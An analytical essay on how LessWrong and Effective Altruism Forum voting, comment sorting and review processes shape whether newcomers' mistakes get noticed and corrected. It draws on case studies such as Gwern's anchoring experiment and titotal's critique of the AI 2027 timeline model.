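A strong vote from someone with fewer than 10 karma counts for no more than a normal vote, so a new user's vote can't show that a comment seems especially important. The weight of a strong vote rises quickly with karma at first, then more slowly. A user needs 500 karma for a 5-point strong vote and 25,000 for a 10-point one. Some older descriptions give normal votes a maximum of 3 points, but a reader of the *LessWrong FAQ* pointed out that the limit has been 2 since February 2020.

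The FAQ's reason for the vote weights is that people who have earned the community's respect and trust should have more influence than people who have just signed up. One user recalled that the team also wanted to keep a rush of new users from overwhelming the site's culture.

But karma rewards activity as well as judgment. People upvote more readily than they downvote, so anyone who comments often tends to gain karma. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a member of the LessWrong team worried that users could gain too much control over the site by posting a lot of superficial criticism. Someone who writes 500 comments that earn 2 points each has 1,000 karma and a 6-point strong vote, the same as someone who writes ten posts that earn 100 points each. The team member suggested that a downvote should subtract two or three times as much karma as an upvote adds. A user who had nearly decided not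 to open an account, because the community seemed cold, replied that this would drive away more people like her.

The Effective Altruism Forum uses a similar system, and its users have complained about it too. One participant in *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. That figure compares the largest and smallest strong votes in the table, but nobody on that forum had even 25,000 karma at the time, so the largest real gap was nine to one. *Revisiting the karma system* makes a more worrying argument that the users with the most karma are usually the most active, and probably the most committed to the community's beliefs, so their heavier votes reinforce opinions that already get plenty of attention. The post adds that one or two strong votes stand out more on comments, which get fewer votes than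 posts.

Some users with heavy votes hold back for this reason. One who could cast 10-point votes rarely used them on comments, because most comments have scores between 0 and 10. Another reviewed six weeks of their own votes and found strong votes on no more than about 2% of comments, but said they often cast strong votes during community controversies. If others behave similarly, a newcomer's thread is unlikely to attract many heavy votes unless it becomes heated.

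### Two objections under one post

Suppose two people object to the post about training a model on stories of honest characters. Ann, who has 5,000 karma, argues that stories can never give a model lasting values. A reader with 25,000 karma strongly upvotes her comment. Ben, who joined last week, asks how the model performed before the training, and six other new users each give his comment a normal upvote.

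Each comment also starts with a normal upvote from its own author, which is worth 2 points for Ann and 1 for Ben. The scores are:

- Ann: 2 + 10 = 12
- Ben: 1 + (6 × 1) = 7

According to *LW Update 2018-08-03* (2018), the site shows comments with the highest karma first unless the reader has chosen another order. Ann's objection therefore appears above Ben's, although only two people voted for hers and seven voted for his. Ben would need upvotes from six more new users to overtake her. If the reader with 25,000 karma had given Ann a normal vote, she would have had 4 points and Ben would have come first. If that reader had also strongly downvoted Ben, his score would have fallen to −3. The site can hide a comment with a low enough score until someone clicks on it.

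Ann may deserve the top place, because the reader who upvoted her could be the only voter who has run such an experiment. But she would get the same 10 points from someone with no relevant experience who shared her pessimism. Hovering over the scores shows that Ann's came from two votes and Ben's from seven, but not who cast them.

An earlier version of LessWrong would probably have put Ben's comment first. *New “Best” comment sorting system* announced a method borrowed from Reddit, which ranks a comment by the lower end of a confidence interval for the share of voters who like it. This value is low when few people have voted. For a comment with *n* upvotes and no downvotes, the lower end of a 95% interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84). If each voter counts once, Ben's seven votes give 0.65 and Ann's two give 0.34.

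LessWrong had adopted this method because sorting by total score favours early comments, which more people see and have time to upvote. That puts an expert who finds the post on the third day at a disadvantage, even if theirs is the best criticism. A user of the current site raised the same problem and asked for comments to be sorted by default in its "magic" order, which takes into account age as well as karma. Someone replied that they thought the team had already done this. If so, Ben's comment could also overtake Ann's by being newer.

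### The front page and the Alignment Forum

Votes on the post itself affect how many potential critics find it. Moderators first decide whether a post belongs on the front page, which is for posts that are relevant to the site's main interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog and appear in the front page's list of latest posts only if a reader chooses to include them.

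The FAQ says that LessWrong ranks this list with the formula used by Hacker News, a site for technology news. In its commonly published form, the formula is

(points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Authors also strongly upvote their own posts by default, so a newcomer's post starts with 1 point and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts with 10. If readers then add 4 points to each, the newcomer's post has a ranking score of 4/4^1.8, or about 0.33, after two hours. The other post scores 13/7^1.8, or about 0.39, after five hours, so it ranks higher despite being three hours older. LessWrong may have changed the formula or its constants since the FAQ was written, but established authors will have some head start as long as their own votes count for more.

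A single comment can also bring a neglected post back into view, because the front page has a chronological feed of recent comments that includes those on personal blog posts. Moderators also select about three posts a week for a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Usually more than half of them opened the email.

Posts and comments on the Alignment Forum have a second score, marked with an omega. Only people with voting rights on that forum can change it, and when they vote on the LessWrong copy, both scores change. A comment can therefore have 12 points on LessWrong and none on the Alignment Forum if nobody who upvoted it has those rights. The omega score is more useful than ordinary karma to a newcomer who wants to know what alignment researchers think of an objection, but comments that nobody has promoted to the Alignment Forum don't have one.

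### Agreement votes

Readers who think a comment is wrong but well argued can upvote it and vote to disagree with it. When the team introduced agreement votes, supporters hoped they would stop readers from downvoting good arguments for unpopular conclusions. Agreement votes don't affect where a comment appears in a thread, which some users regretted. One said he had always voted based on both how glad he was that someone had written a comment and how much he agreed with it, because he preferred to recommend true comments.

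Another user found the separate karma and agreement scores discouraging. One of their comments had 8 karma and −9 agreement, and they couldn't tell whether some readers had thought it good but wrong or whether different people had cast the two sets of votes.

It is also unclear how well the two scores separate quality from agreement. One user offered to bet that they would move together except in a few cases, such as excellent arguments that people reject and true remarks that add nothing. In *Would it be possible to add a forum-wide search/sorting option for comments*, another user said that karma was still usually strongly correlated with agreement, and so wanted to search for high-karma comments that many people disagreed with, because readers had probably upvoted those for their arguments. Neither gave a measured correlation.

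Agreement votes may reduce the written criticism newcomers receive. Before they were introduced, readers who disagreed with a comment had to say why if they wanted others to know. One user suspected that clicking the new button would satisfy the urge to object. If he was right, a newcomer defending her experiment in the comments might learn that six people disagree with her without learning what any of them thinks is wrong. Readers can't cast agreement votes on the post itself, so anyone who thinks its conclusion is false still has to comment, downvote it or say nothing.

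### Votes deep in a thread

Fewer people vote as an exchange goes on. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka wrote that in threads with Achmiz, he thought the first critical comment usually got upvotes because readers rarely downvote questions. By his account, after about three levels of replies, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. If the moderators didn't vote, the author's answers reliably lost points while Achmiz's comments gained them. If they did, the scores swung wildly, because everyone involved had heavily weighted votes.

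When a newcomer and an established critic argue in a thread, the newcomer's reply might start at 1 point and the critic's at 2. If one user with a 10-point strong vote upvotes the critic and downvotes the newcomer, the critic has 12 points and the newcomer has −9. The newcomer may conclude that the site's users have sided against her, when only one has voted. A moderator with the same voting power could restore both scores, but only if one happens to be reading.

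Habryka said that he wasn't confident in this account. He and the rest of the team look at vote data only when they suspect serious abuse, such as someone voting from several accounts. He was also describing threads involving one unusual commenter, so exchanges under newcomers' posts may go differently. Anyone could check part of his account, because the site shows how many votes each comment has. Counting the votes at each level of replies would show how fast voting falls off, but not whether the remaining voters are moderators.

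Heavy votes can also make voting less anonymous. One user noted that when only two people are talking and a comment suddenly gains or loses a lot of points, it's fairly obvious who voted. A newcomer who sees her reply drop by 10 points may take it as a rebuke from the well-known person she is arguing with, even if someone else cast the vote.

### What early reactions do to a score

In 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that the first comment under many of the highest-scoring posts opened with the word "upvoted". He thought such comments made other readers more likely to upvote. Someone replied that a good post could produce both the comment and the votes. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and long-standing contributor to the site, ran a small randomised test to find out, described in *LW anchoring experiment*.

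After publishing a post, Gwern tossed a coin. On heads, he used a second account to comment "Upvoted", and on tails "Downvoted", with a stock reason such as "not at all obvious" or "too heavy on math". He didn't actually vote. He recorded the post's score 30 days later. He also invited frequent authors to join in and gave participants the second account's password. He meant to continue for a year but stopped by September, partly because the work of disguising the account was discouraging him from posting.

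By then he had results for 17 posts. The eight that got a positive comment averaged 44 points, and the nine that got a negative one averaged about 21. One post by Scott Alexander, with 120 points, accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the positive group averages 33.

A rank test, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, gave a p-value of 0.11 for all 17 posts. This means that if the comments had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in nine. Without Alexander's, the p-value was 0.20. Gwern also fitted a model that made the effect look almost certain, but that model assumes that the variance of the scores is about equal to their average. In the negative group, the variance was more than six times the average. Gwern concluded that there might or might not be an effect. The experiment was too small to rule out either a large effect or no effect.

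The fake negative comments ended up with an average score of about −6 and the fake positive ones with a score close to zero, although their reasons were equally empty. Gwern inferred that LessWrong is hostile to badly argued criticism but not to empty praise. This hostility should discourage lazy attacks on newcomers, but it also means a commenter risks more by posting a weak objection than by congratulating the author, which doesn't help newcomers who want objections.

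*Social Influence Bias* (2013) reports a larger experiment with clearer effects, in which Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave comments on a social news site an early positive or negative vote. The positive vote made later users 32% more likely to add one of their own and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After an early negative vote, users tended to correct the score. This suggests that an unfair downvote does less lasting damage to an objection than an undeserved upvote does to the order of the thread. The effect of positive votes depended on the topic, so these percentages may not hold for arguments about AI.

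LessWrong differs in ways that could make such herding stronger or weaker. An early strong upvote can add 10 points or more and lift a comment above others, so more people read it. But some LessWrong users vote to bring a comment to the score they think it deserves. One said that if two equally good comments by new users had 10 and 18 points, he might strongly downvote the second to bring it down to 10 and leave the first alone.

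Another user objected that people should vote on what they think of a comment and ignore its current score, because otherwise the result depends on the order in which they vote. Someone replied that when people vote independently, a comment's score depends on how many people read it as well as how good it is. The objector later came to think that voting towards a target score might convey more information. But this practice also means that a newcomer can lose points for a comment that nobody thinks is bad, if voters think its score is too high.

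### Well-known names

An author's name can change how experts judge identical work. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate. They showed some referees only the laureate's name, others only the associate's, and others no name. Of the referees who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the associate's name.

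LessWrong users suspect that something similar happens in comment threads. In a discussion of *Should you write longer comments?*, one user said they had seen a comment by Yudkowsky get many upvotes when someone else had received few or none for basically the same insight. The same user thought Yudkowsky's long comments did tend to be especially insightful, so readers who favour them aren't necessarily making a mistake. It is also sensible for readers to rely on a critic's record when they can't check an objection themselves.

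Huber and colleagues changed the name on the work that referees were judging. Readers may judge a post by an unknown newcomer more harshly than they would if a well-known researcher had written it, and they could judge a newcomer's objection more harshly for the same reason. But the experiment doesn't show how readers weigh a famous critic against an unknown author, and Muchnik and his co-authors tested the effect of votes, not names. Neither study shows whether the objections that get less attention than a prominent commenter's are better.

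A well-known commenter may help the newcomer even if he gets more credit than he deserves. His followers may open a thread they would otherwise have skipped, and one of them may ask about the untrained model. But readers who would have thought the question through themselves may instead accept his answer. Someone could study this by hiding names and scores from a random half of readers. LessWrong users once had a tool, the anti-kibitzer, that hid both for anyone who turned it on, but it seems nobody used it for such an experiment.

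### What karma measures

The FAQ tells users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. That is different from asking which objection is correct or most important. Readers can also only vote on objections they understand well enough to judge.

Two members of the team that runs the Effective Altruism Forum argued that posts about the community tend to score higher because more people feel able to vote on them than can judge a technical post. Most votes are upvotes, so more voters usually means a higher score. A high score keeps the post on the front page, where it gets more votes. In 2022, all ten of the forum's highest-scoring posts were about the community, although such posts received less than a third of all karma.

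The same thing could happen to the objections under a newcomer's post. Suppose every vote is worth 1 point, and 30 readers vote on a comment about the word "robust", with 24 upvoting it and 6 downvoting it. Only 8 readers know enough to judge a comment about random starting points, and all 8 upvote it. The first comment gets 18 points from voters and the second gets 8, so the comment with more opposition ranks higher. If Shah is right that few forum commenters know enough machine learning to judge technical details, the objections he most wants to see will also have the fewest qualified voters.

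Some users of the Effective Altruism Forum defended its scores. One said that high karma was a useful sign that ordinary readers would find a post interesting and accessible. She thought bad posts seldom got high karma, but good posts often scored low if they were technical or had few readers. This would mean that a newcomer should usually answer high-scoring objections but shouldn't ignore low-scoring ones.

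A comment's length also seems to affect its votes. *Should you write longer comments?*, by the user cleonid, compared the length of LessWrong comments with the votes they received. For each of the ten top contributors at the time, comments of more than 1,000 characters had higher average ratings than shorter ones. For Yudkowsky and Alexander, upvotes rose almost in proportion to length. But most users' long comments also attracted more downvotes, and for most users length explained no more than 20% of the variation in ratings.

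A reader reanalysed about 3,100 comments by Yudkowsky and 1,400 by Alexander and found that longer comments tended to score noticeably higher for Alexander but only slightly higher for Yudkowsky. The reader warned that neither man was representative. Others pointed out that one couldn't conclude from the figures that making a comment longer would improve its score, since people may write more when they have more to say. To test this, one suggested showing a long and a short version of the same comment to different groups of readers.

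Participants disagreed about what would be a better measure than votes. One preferred to look at how thoughtful the replies were. Another answered that some of his most carefully researched work had drawn relatively few replies because people could dispute little of it without serious effort. Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 comparing the karma of LessWrong comments with independent judgments of their quality, so the size of any mismatch is unknown.

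One user in the discussion of comment length believed that many short comments that only ask for clarification get less karma than their importance warrants. A question such as "How did the model do before training?" is only 37 characters long, but a newcomer who receives it should answer it even if it has 1 point and sits at the bottom of the page.

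## Whether the threads correct errors or reward confident writing

A question with 1 point can still lead a newcomer to go back and test her untrained model. But the thread corrects the error only if it changes what she or her readers believe. Some of this is visible to an outsider reading the page.

| Step | What a reader can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices a flaw | A comment that describes it | People who noticed and didn't comment |
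| Readers see the objection | Its place in the thread, its score and the number of votes | How many people read it |
| The author answers or concedes | A reply or an edit | Private messages, and the reason for any silence |
| The post or its readers' beliefs change | An edit note, a new title, a reader who admits to a change of mind | Unmarked edits, and people who read the post earlier and never came back |

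Corrections can be rare even if each step toward one usually succeeds. Suppose 100 newcomers' posts contain a serious flaw. Someone points it out in 60 cases, readers see the objection in 45 of those, the author answers in 30, and the author revises the post in 15. Each step succeeds at least half the time, but 85 posts stay wrong. A thread that completes every step can also make a post worse, if the objection is mistaken and the author revises the post to satisfy it.

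### Corrections in real threads

One thread that completed all four steps concerned a paper on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into pieces that researchers can try to interpret. A commenter named Sam pointed out a mathematical error. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, one of the paper's authors, thanked Sam and replied that the team had corrected two equations and added a footnote explaining the derivation. He posted drafts of the new equations and a revised figure showing that the paper's overall conclusions hadn't changed. He said he expected the new version to go online the following week.

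Sam's objection was about particular equations, so the authors could check it and other readers could see exactly what they had changed. It was also fairly easy to concede, because the main result survived. A newcomer who learns that her model was nearly as honest before the training may have to give up her main result, so she has more reason to resist the criticism.

Sometimes a thread changes a reader's mind, but its effect on the post is unclear. *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* argued that making AI more capable does more good than harm, partly because alignment may well get solved by default. One reader strongly disagreed but wanted to upvote the post because it gave reasons for an unpopular view. Another user, Akash, had downvoted it for weak reasoning, taking care not to do so merely because of disagreement. After reading Akash's comments and rereading the post,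 the first reader largely agreed with Akash, decided that their own standards had been too low, and ended up not voting. Other people know this only because the reader edited their comment to say so.

Another objection in the thread compared the author's position to having a disease that has a 50–70% chance of clearing up by itself and otherwise kills you. You would still look for a treatment. The critic took the 50–70% from the author's estimate of the chance that alignment gets solved by default, but one version of *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* gives 90–99.9% in the same sentence. The difference matters to the objection because the higher estimate lowers the chance of dying from 30–50% to 0.1–10%. Somebody changed the number, and without a dated note, a later reader can't tell whether the criticism made the author more or less confident.

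The revision of *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* is easier to see. The post began as a long response, laying out evidence, to a user called Amalthea, who had complained that the author was simply claiming to be right. The author later added to the title that they didn't endorse this version and would upload a new one soon. Anyone who sees the title in a list gets the warning before opening the post, but can't tell from it which arguments the author has given up.

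Objections can also target an opinion that the post doesn't state. One author wrote that people had largely invented classical alignment theory before they had access to modern language models. The author thought this fact was worth noting and left the question of whether the theory still applies for another post. By the author's account, some upset readers tried to infer the author's opinion from the statement. Those readers might say that people usually mention a theory's age to suggest that it's out of date. Even so, arguing about the author's unstated opinion doesn't identify anything in the post to correct.

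None of these authors was clearly a newcomer. Rajamanoharan was an established researcher, and the author who answered Amalthea was already arguing in comment threads. Nobody seems to have published a similar history of newcomers' threads from 2025 or 2026. These are also selected cases, so they show what can happen in a thread but not how often it happens.

A researcher who counted the replies to a random sample of first posts could estimate this rate too. She would have to save each post on the day it appeared to find unmarked edits. She would also have to ask people who know the subject to judge whether each objection was right, without seeing the author's reply. Otherwise, a thread in which a newcomer apologised for a correct claim would count as a success.

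### A famous forecast and its critic

Readers are more likely to check work thoroughly when its author has a large audience. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo and fellow forecaster Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Appendices cover the forecasts behind the story. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

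That June, titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code for one of the appendices. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticised the appendix's estimate of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the appendix's two methods starts from the AI's time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Length here means how long a person would need. The forecasters set the horizon at 15 minutes and gave a large share of the probability to a curve on which it doubles faster and faster. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Added together, all the doublings take

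4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The sum doesn't include the starting horizon, so the curve would reach infinity on the same day even if today's AI could manage only a nanosecond of work. titotal thought a curve that behaves so oddly needed strong evidence, and found none.

The forecasters answered this at length about six months later in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). They tie doubling speed to how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI would be further back on the curve, where doublings take longer. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. On their account, the first of these would take 4.5/0.9³⁶, or about 200 months, and the infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away.

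That removes the absurdity if doubling really does get easier as tasks get longer. The forecasters' main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. titotal doubted that doubling gets easier for language models, because they learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. He hadn't worked in an AI lab and told readers not to take his word for it. The forecasters admitted that they had explained their reasoning badly. But on reflection they thought they should have given accelerating growth more than its original 45% weight, which moved them further from titotal's view on this point.

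They did concede a programming error. The model assumes that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, from about 1.1 times the normal pace at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this only with the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the normal pace back:

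1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code therefore made research in the model speed up too early, which made the forecast date earlier. titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. The results did not match the forecasters' own estimates of how much AI had helped in the past, and for some earlier years they gave a pace below 1, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down.

On Lifland's settings, fixing this error moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. The team also made the other repairs that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, plus a few of its own. Together, these changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

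AI companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, and the forecasters had taken this as a sign that progress was accelerating. They also dropped this argument after titotal showed that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. Lifland agreed that a graph the team had posted on social media didn't match a typical run of the model, and apologised for updating the forecast without announcing it.

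Anyone who read only the first exchange would have underestimated the criticisms. Lifland initially replied that they weren't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, but he later added a note that they might be.

The critique wasn't entirely right either, and titotal added a note saying he had simplified the effects of the model's random sampling. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply to the critique, praised his technical work but found him much more confident in his philosophical conclusions than in his claims about timelines. One of those conclusions was that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support. The forecasters replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future of AI, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

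### Whether the review came too late

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the exchange had worked as it should. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), he disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had cited the critique as proof that arguments about AI risk need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz considered the exchange peer review, since the forecasters had published a model, a stranger had publicly criticized it in detail, and they were repairing it. Readers had also seen the critique, which had 273 karma on LessWrong when Mowshowitz wrote and 213 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it later reached 286.

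A commenter on his post replied that journal referees would have scrutinized the model this closely before publication, when the forecasters could still have fixed it for everyone. The commenter argued that most people who read *AI 2027* would never see titotal's critique or a corrected version. They couldn't check the method themselves, so they would see many pages of serious-looking analysis and assume the forecasters knew what they were doing. The commenter also found the early answers unsatisfying because the forecasters had accepted some points without clearly explaining why they ignored others.

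The commenter is right that a correction in June does little for someone who visited the website in April and moved on. But it's less clear that referees would have found the bug. The forecasters said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, though some saw only parts of it, and another user recalled a lot of technical disagreement in the shared drafts. The error still got through. titotal found it by working through about 300 lines of code, and a referee who read only the description of the method would probably have missed it too.

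The case is even less encouraging for newcomers. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for its predictions to fail, but he changed his mind because it kept spreading and a video about it had millions of views. Mowshowitz advised people who want peer review to earn it by getting views. The most thorough check went to a famous piece of work, as we would expect from Wei Dai's argument about what critics stand to gain. A newcomer who makes the same mistake in 300 lines of code may never find out.

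### The annual review

LessWrong's annual review opens older posts to criticism again. In the usual format, as LessWrong describes it, users spend two weeks casting preliminary votes on the posts they think deserve consideration. Posts with two of these votes go on to a month of discussion, when people write reviews and critiques. Posts with at least one written review go on to a final two-week vote.

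By then, people may have tested a post's claims, or tried to build on them and failed. But a late review is a poor way to catch small mistakes. In an earlier discussion of how to review alignment work, one participant thought detailed checks were more useful soon after publication, and a later review was better for judging whether the whole idea was worthwhile. He still wanted someone to check the details before the site honoured a post for its long-term value.

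*Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives the numbers for posts written in 2024:

| Stage | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 | 100% |
| Nominated | 671 | 13.9% |
| At least one review and a positive vote total | 196 | 4.1% |
| Displayed in the results | 50 | 1.0% |

Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. These totals don't separate newcomers' posts from the rest. If the newcomer with the honesty experiment had the same odds as everyone else, her post would have about a one in seven chance of a nomination. Her real chances are probably lower, because at least two people have to remember her post and value it long after it left the front page. A post with an obvious flaw is even less likely to get that far. The review can correct influential posts that turned out to be wrong, but it seldom helps a beginner whose argument nobody checked when it was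 first posted.

Even a written review may not change many votes. The organiser who announced the results thanked Davis, whose reviews voters had disagreed with more than anyone else's. At least one of these reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote, "which not many reviews accomplished". This is one voter's experience, and a review could still help readers who find the post later.

Active users may also have more say in the final vote. Each voter in the review of 2024 posts could spend 500 points. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review, worried that this would in effect give the most active users more voting power, because most people wouldn't have read enough posts to use all their points. The commenter expected to raise some scores just to spend the points. Another participant asked why a post that nobody had reviewed was still eligible.

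The review has also opened voting to more users. In the first review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The second let less experienced users vote too, but gave more weight to those with at least 1,000 karma by displaying their results. The team also tried other ways of counting the votes and found no major differences among the top 40 or 50 posts, so letting less experienced users vote probably made little difference to which posts won. A newcomer can now vote in the review even if nobody nominates her own work.

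### Whether a sure tone wins votes

Most readers vote on a post long before any annual review, and often before anyone has checked its argument. A reader who can't check a claim may take the author's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. If LessWrong readers rely on it, a post written in a confident tone should score higher than a carefully hedged post making the same argument.

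Nobody seems to have tested whether LessWrong readers reward confident writing. The experiments on early votes and famous names changed a score or a name, but not the tone of the writing. The site's customs should discourage a confident tone, because the moderators list stating uncertainty among the basics they expect, and readers learn to look for it. titotal expressed plenty of uncertainty in his critique, warning that blog posts are full of errors by default and that readers should be sceptical of his too.

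But he also put the word "bad" in the title. Mowshowitz thought the word was too harsh for such a careful critique. Nanda defended it, because many people read only the title and titotal wanted to tell a broad audience that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. If Nanda is right, a writer may do best by being blunt in the title and cautious in the text. The critique's high score is consistent with that, but readers may also have just admired the work that went into it.

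Even authors who value being open about uncertainty have reasons to play it down. One commenter complained that the *AI 2027* graphs looked like extrapolations of existing trends but depended heavily on numbers the forecasters had chosen by intuition. Lifland agreed that the graphs could mislead people. He was still reluctant to add a prominent warning, because he feared that readers outside LessWrong would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

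Stating uncertainty can also win a writer undeserved credit. The reader who nearly upvoted *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* was impressed by how reasonably the author presented an unpopular view, but thought they had been too generous after Akash criticized the reasoning. Users of the site admire the style that misled this reader, and a newcomer could learn to write phrases such as "I'm about 70% confident" without any basis for the number.

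A confident writer does have more to lose if someone exposes a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks an unknown author is equally likely to be careful or careless. When careful authors say they are certain, they are wrong 5% of the time, while careless authors are wrong 40% of the time. If this author says she is certain and turns out to be wrong, the chance that she is careful drops from 50% to 11%:

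0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

Now suppose she says she is 70% sure. Careful authors who say this are wrong 30% of the time, and careless ones are still wrong 40% of the time. After the same mistake, the chance that she is careful drops only to 43%.

An author who is confidently wrong loses readers' respect only if someone finds the mistake and those readers hear about it. The votes she won by sounding certain stay on the post unless the voters change them. So confident writing is more likely to help authors whose posts few people check, including most newcomers. It would probably backfire for *AI 2027*, which invited criticism and offered to pay for it.

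### AI-written posts that readers upvoted

Posts written by language models might show whether readers vote for style, because the models can produce fluent, confident prose on almost any subject. In 2026 a LessWrong moderator wrote that he had seen some poor, clearly AI-written posts reach about 20 karma. Murphy had treated that score as a sign of readers' interest when he looked for neglected research. The moderator thought that readers who pay attention can cope with AI-assisted writing, but that people often read without concentrating.

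He gave no links or count, and we can't tell from the karma alone how many people the posts fooled. Two strong votes of 10 points each would be enough, and so would 20 ordinary votes. Readers may also have upvoted the posts because they liked the topic or agreed with the conclusion. We also don't know whether the same posts would have scored lower in a more hesitant tone. His report suggests that some readers fail to notice empty writing, which is different from preferring confident writing.

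The same moderator described a smaller case that ended better. When he complained about recent AI writing, a user offered an example of an AI-written comment they thought was decent. After a few people objected, the user looked at it again and agreed it was less meaningful than it had seemed. As with Akash's criticism, the user noticed the weakness only when others pointed it out.

Another user agreed with the moderator that writing something yourself is a kind of proof of work, and that language models greatly weaken that proof. Readers once had some reason to trust a long, polished post because the author must have spent hours on it, but such a post may now take only a few minutes. This hurts honest newcomers in particular, because readers have no earlier posts to judge them by.

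A critic of the site's AI rules wanted moderators to judge posts by their content, not by whether a model wrote them. By his count, moderators had rejected only about a dozen posts by hand under the AI-writing rule in six months, the automatic detector had made most of the rejections, and the site had accepted 507 posts in February 2026 alone. He thought it might be worth letting up to 10% of posts be AI-written to find out whether any were good. A moderator told him to look through the rejected posts and say whether allowing unmarked AI text would improve the site.

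If readers reliably voted down weak posts, the critic's plan would do little harm beyond taking up some of their time. The posts that reached 20 karma are evidence that readers don't always do this. But one moderator recalled these few posts from memory, and he may have forgotten the ones that readers voted down at once.

### How to test tone separately from quality

A researcher could test whether tone matters by writing two versions of the same argument and showing them to different readers. She might start with 20 short alignment arguments, ten sound and ten with a flaw that specialists had agreed on beforehand. For example, a newcomer might write in one version that her results "clearly show" that training on stories made the model more honest, and in the other that she thinks they show this. Both versions would include the same results, 190 honest answers before the training and 196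 after.

The hedged version must not contain extra information. If it mentioned that the gain could be due to chance, it would give readers the objection they are supposed to find, and it would be a better post as well as a less confident one. Stated probabilities cause a similar problem, since "95% likely" and "70% likely" are different claims and the evidence may support only one. She should keep any such numbers the same and change only the wording around them. Before the experiment, judges could check that the two versions make the same claims and are about equally long and clear.

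She would recruit LessWrong users who had agreed to take part in a study of how people judge arguments, without telling them it was about tone. Each would read one version of one argument, with no name or score attached, then say how they would vote and whether they saw a flaw. This would avoid posting fake comments under real posts, as Gwern did, and keep one reader's vote from influencing the next. If 50% of readers would upvote the hedged versions and 60% the confident ones, she would need about 385 readers per tone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 770, is more than twice the number of people who voted in the review of 2024 posts, so she might have to recruit on the Effective Altruism Forum too.

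After the vote, she would show half the readers of the flawed arguments a comment that explained the flaw. The other half would get a long thread with the same comment near the bottom. Both groups would then vote again. Among readers who saw the comment, a confident tone might win more votes at first and then lose more of them, as we would expect from the example with careful and careless authors. If readers in the second group kept their first votes because they never scrolled down to the comment, a confident tone could still win votes on LessWrong, even though its readers punish confident mistakes when they see them.
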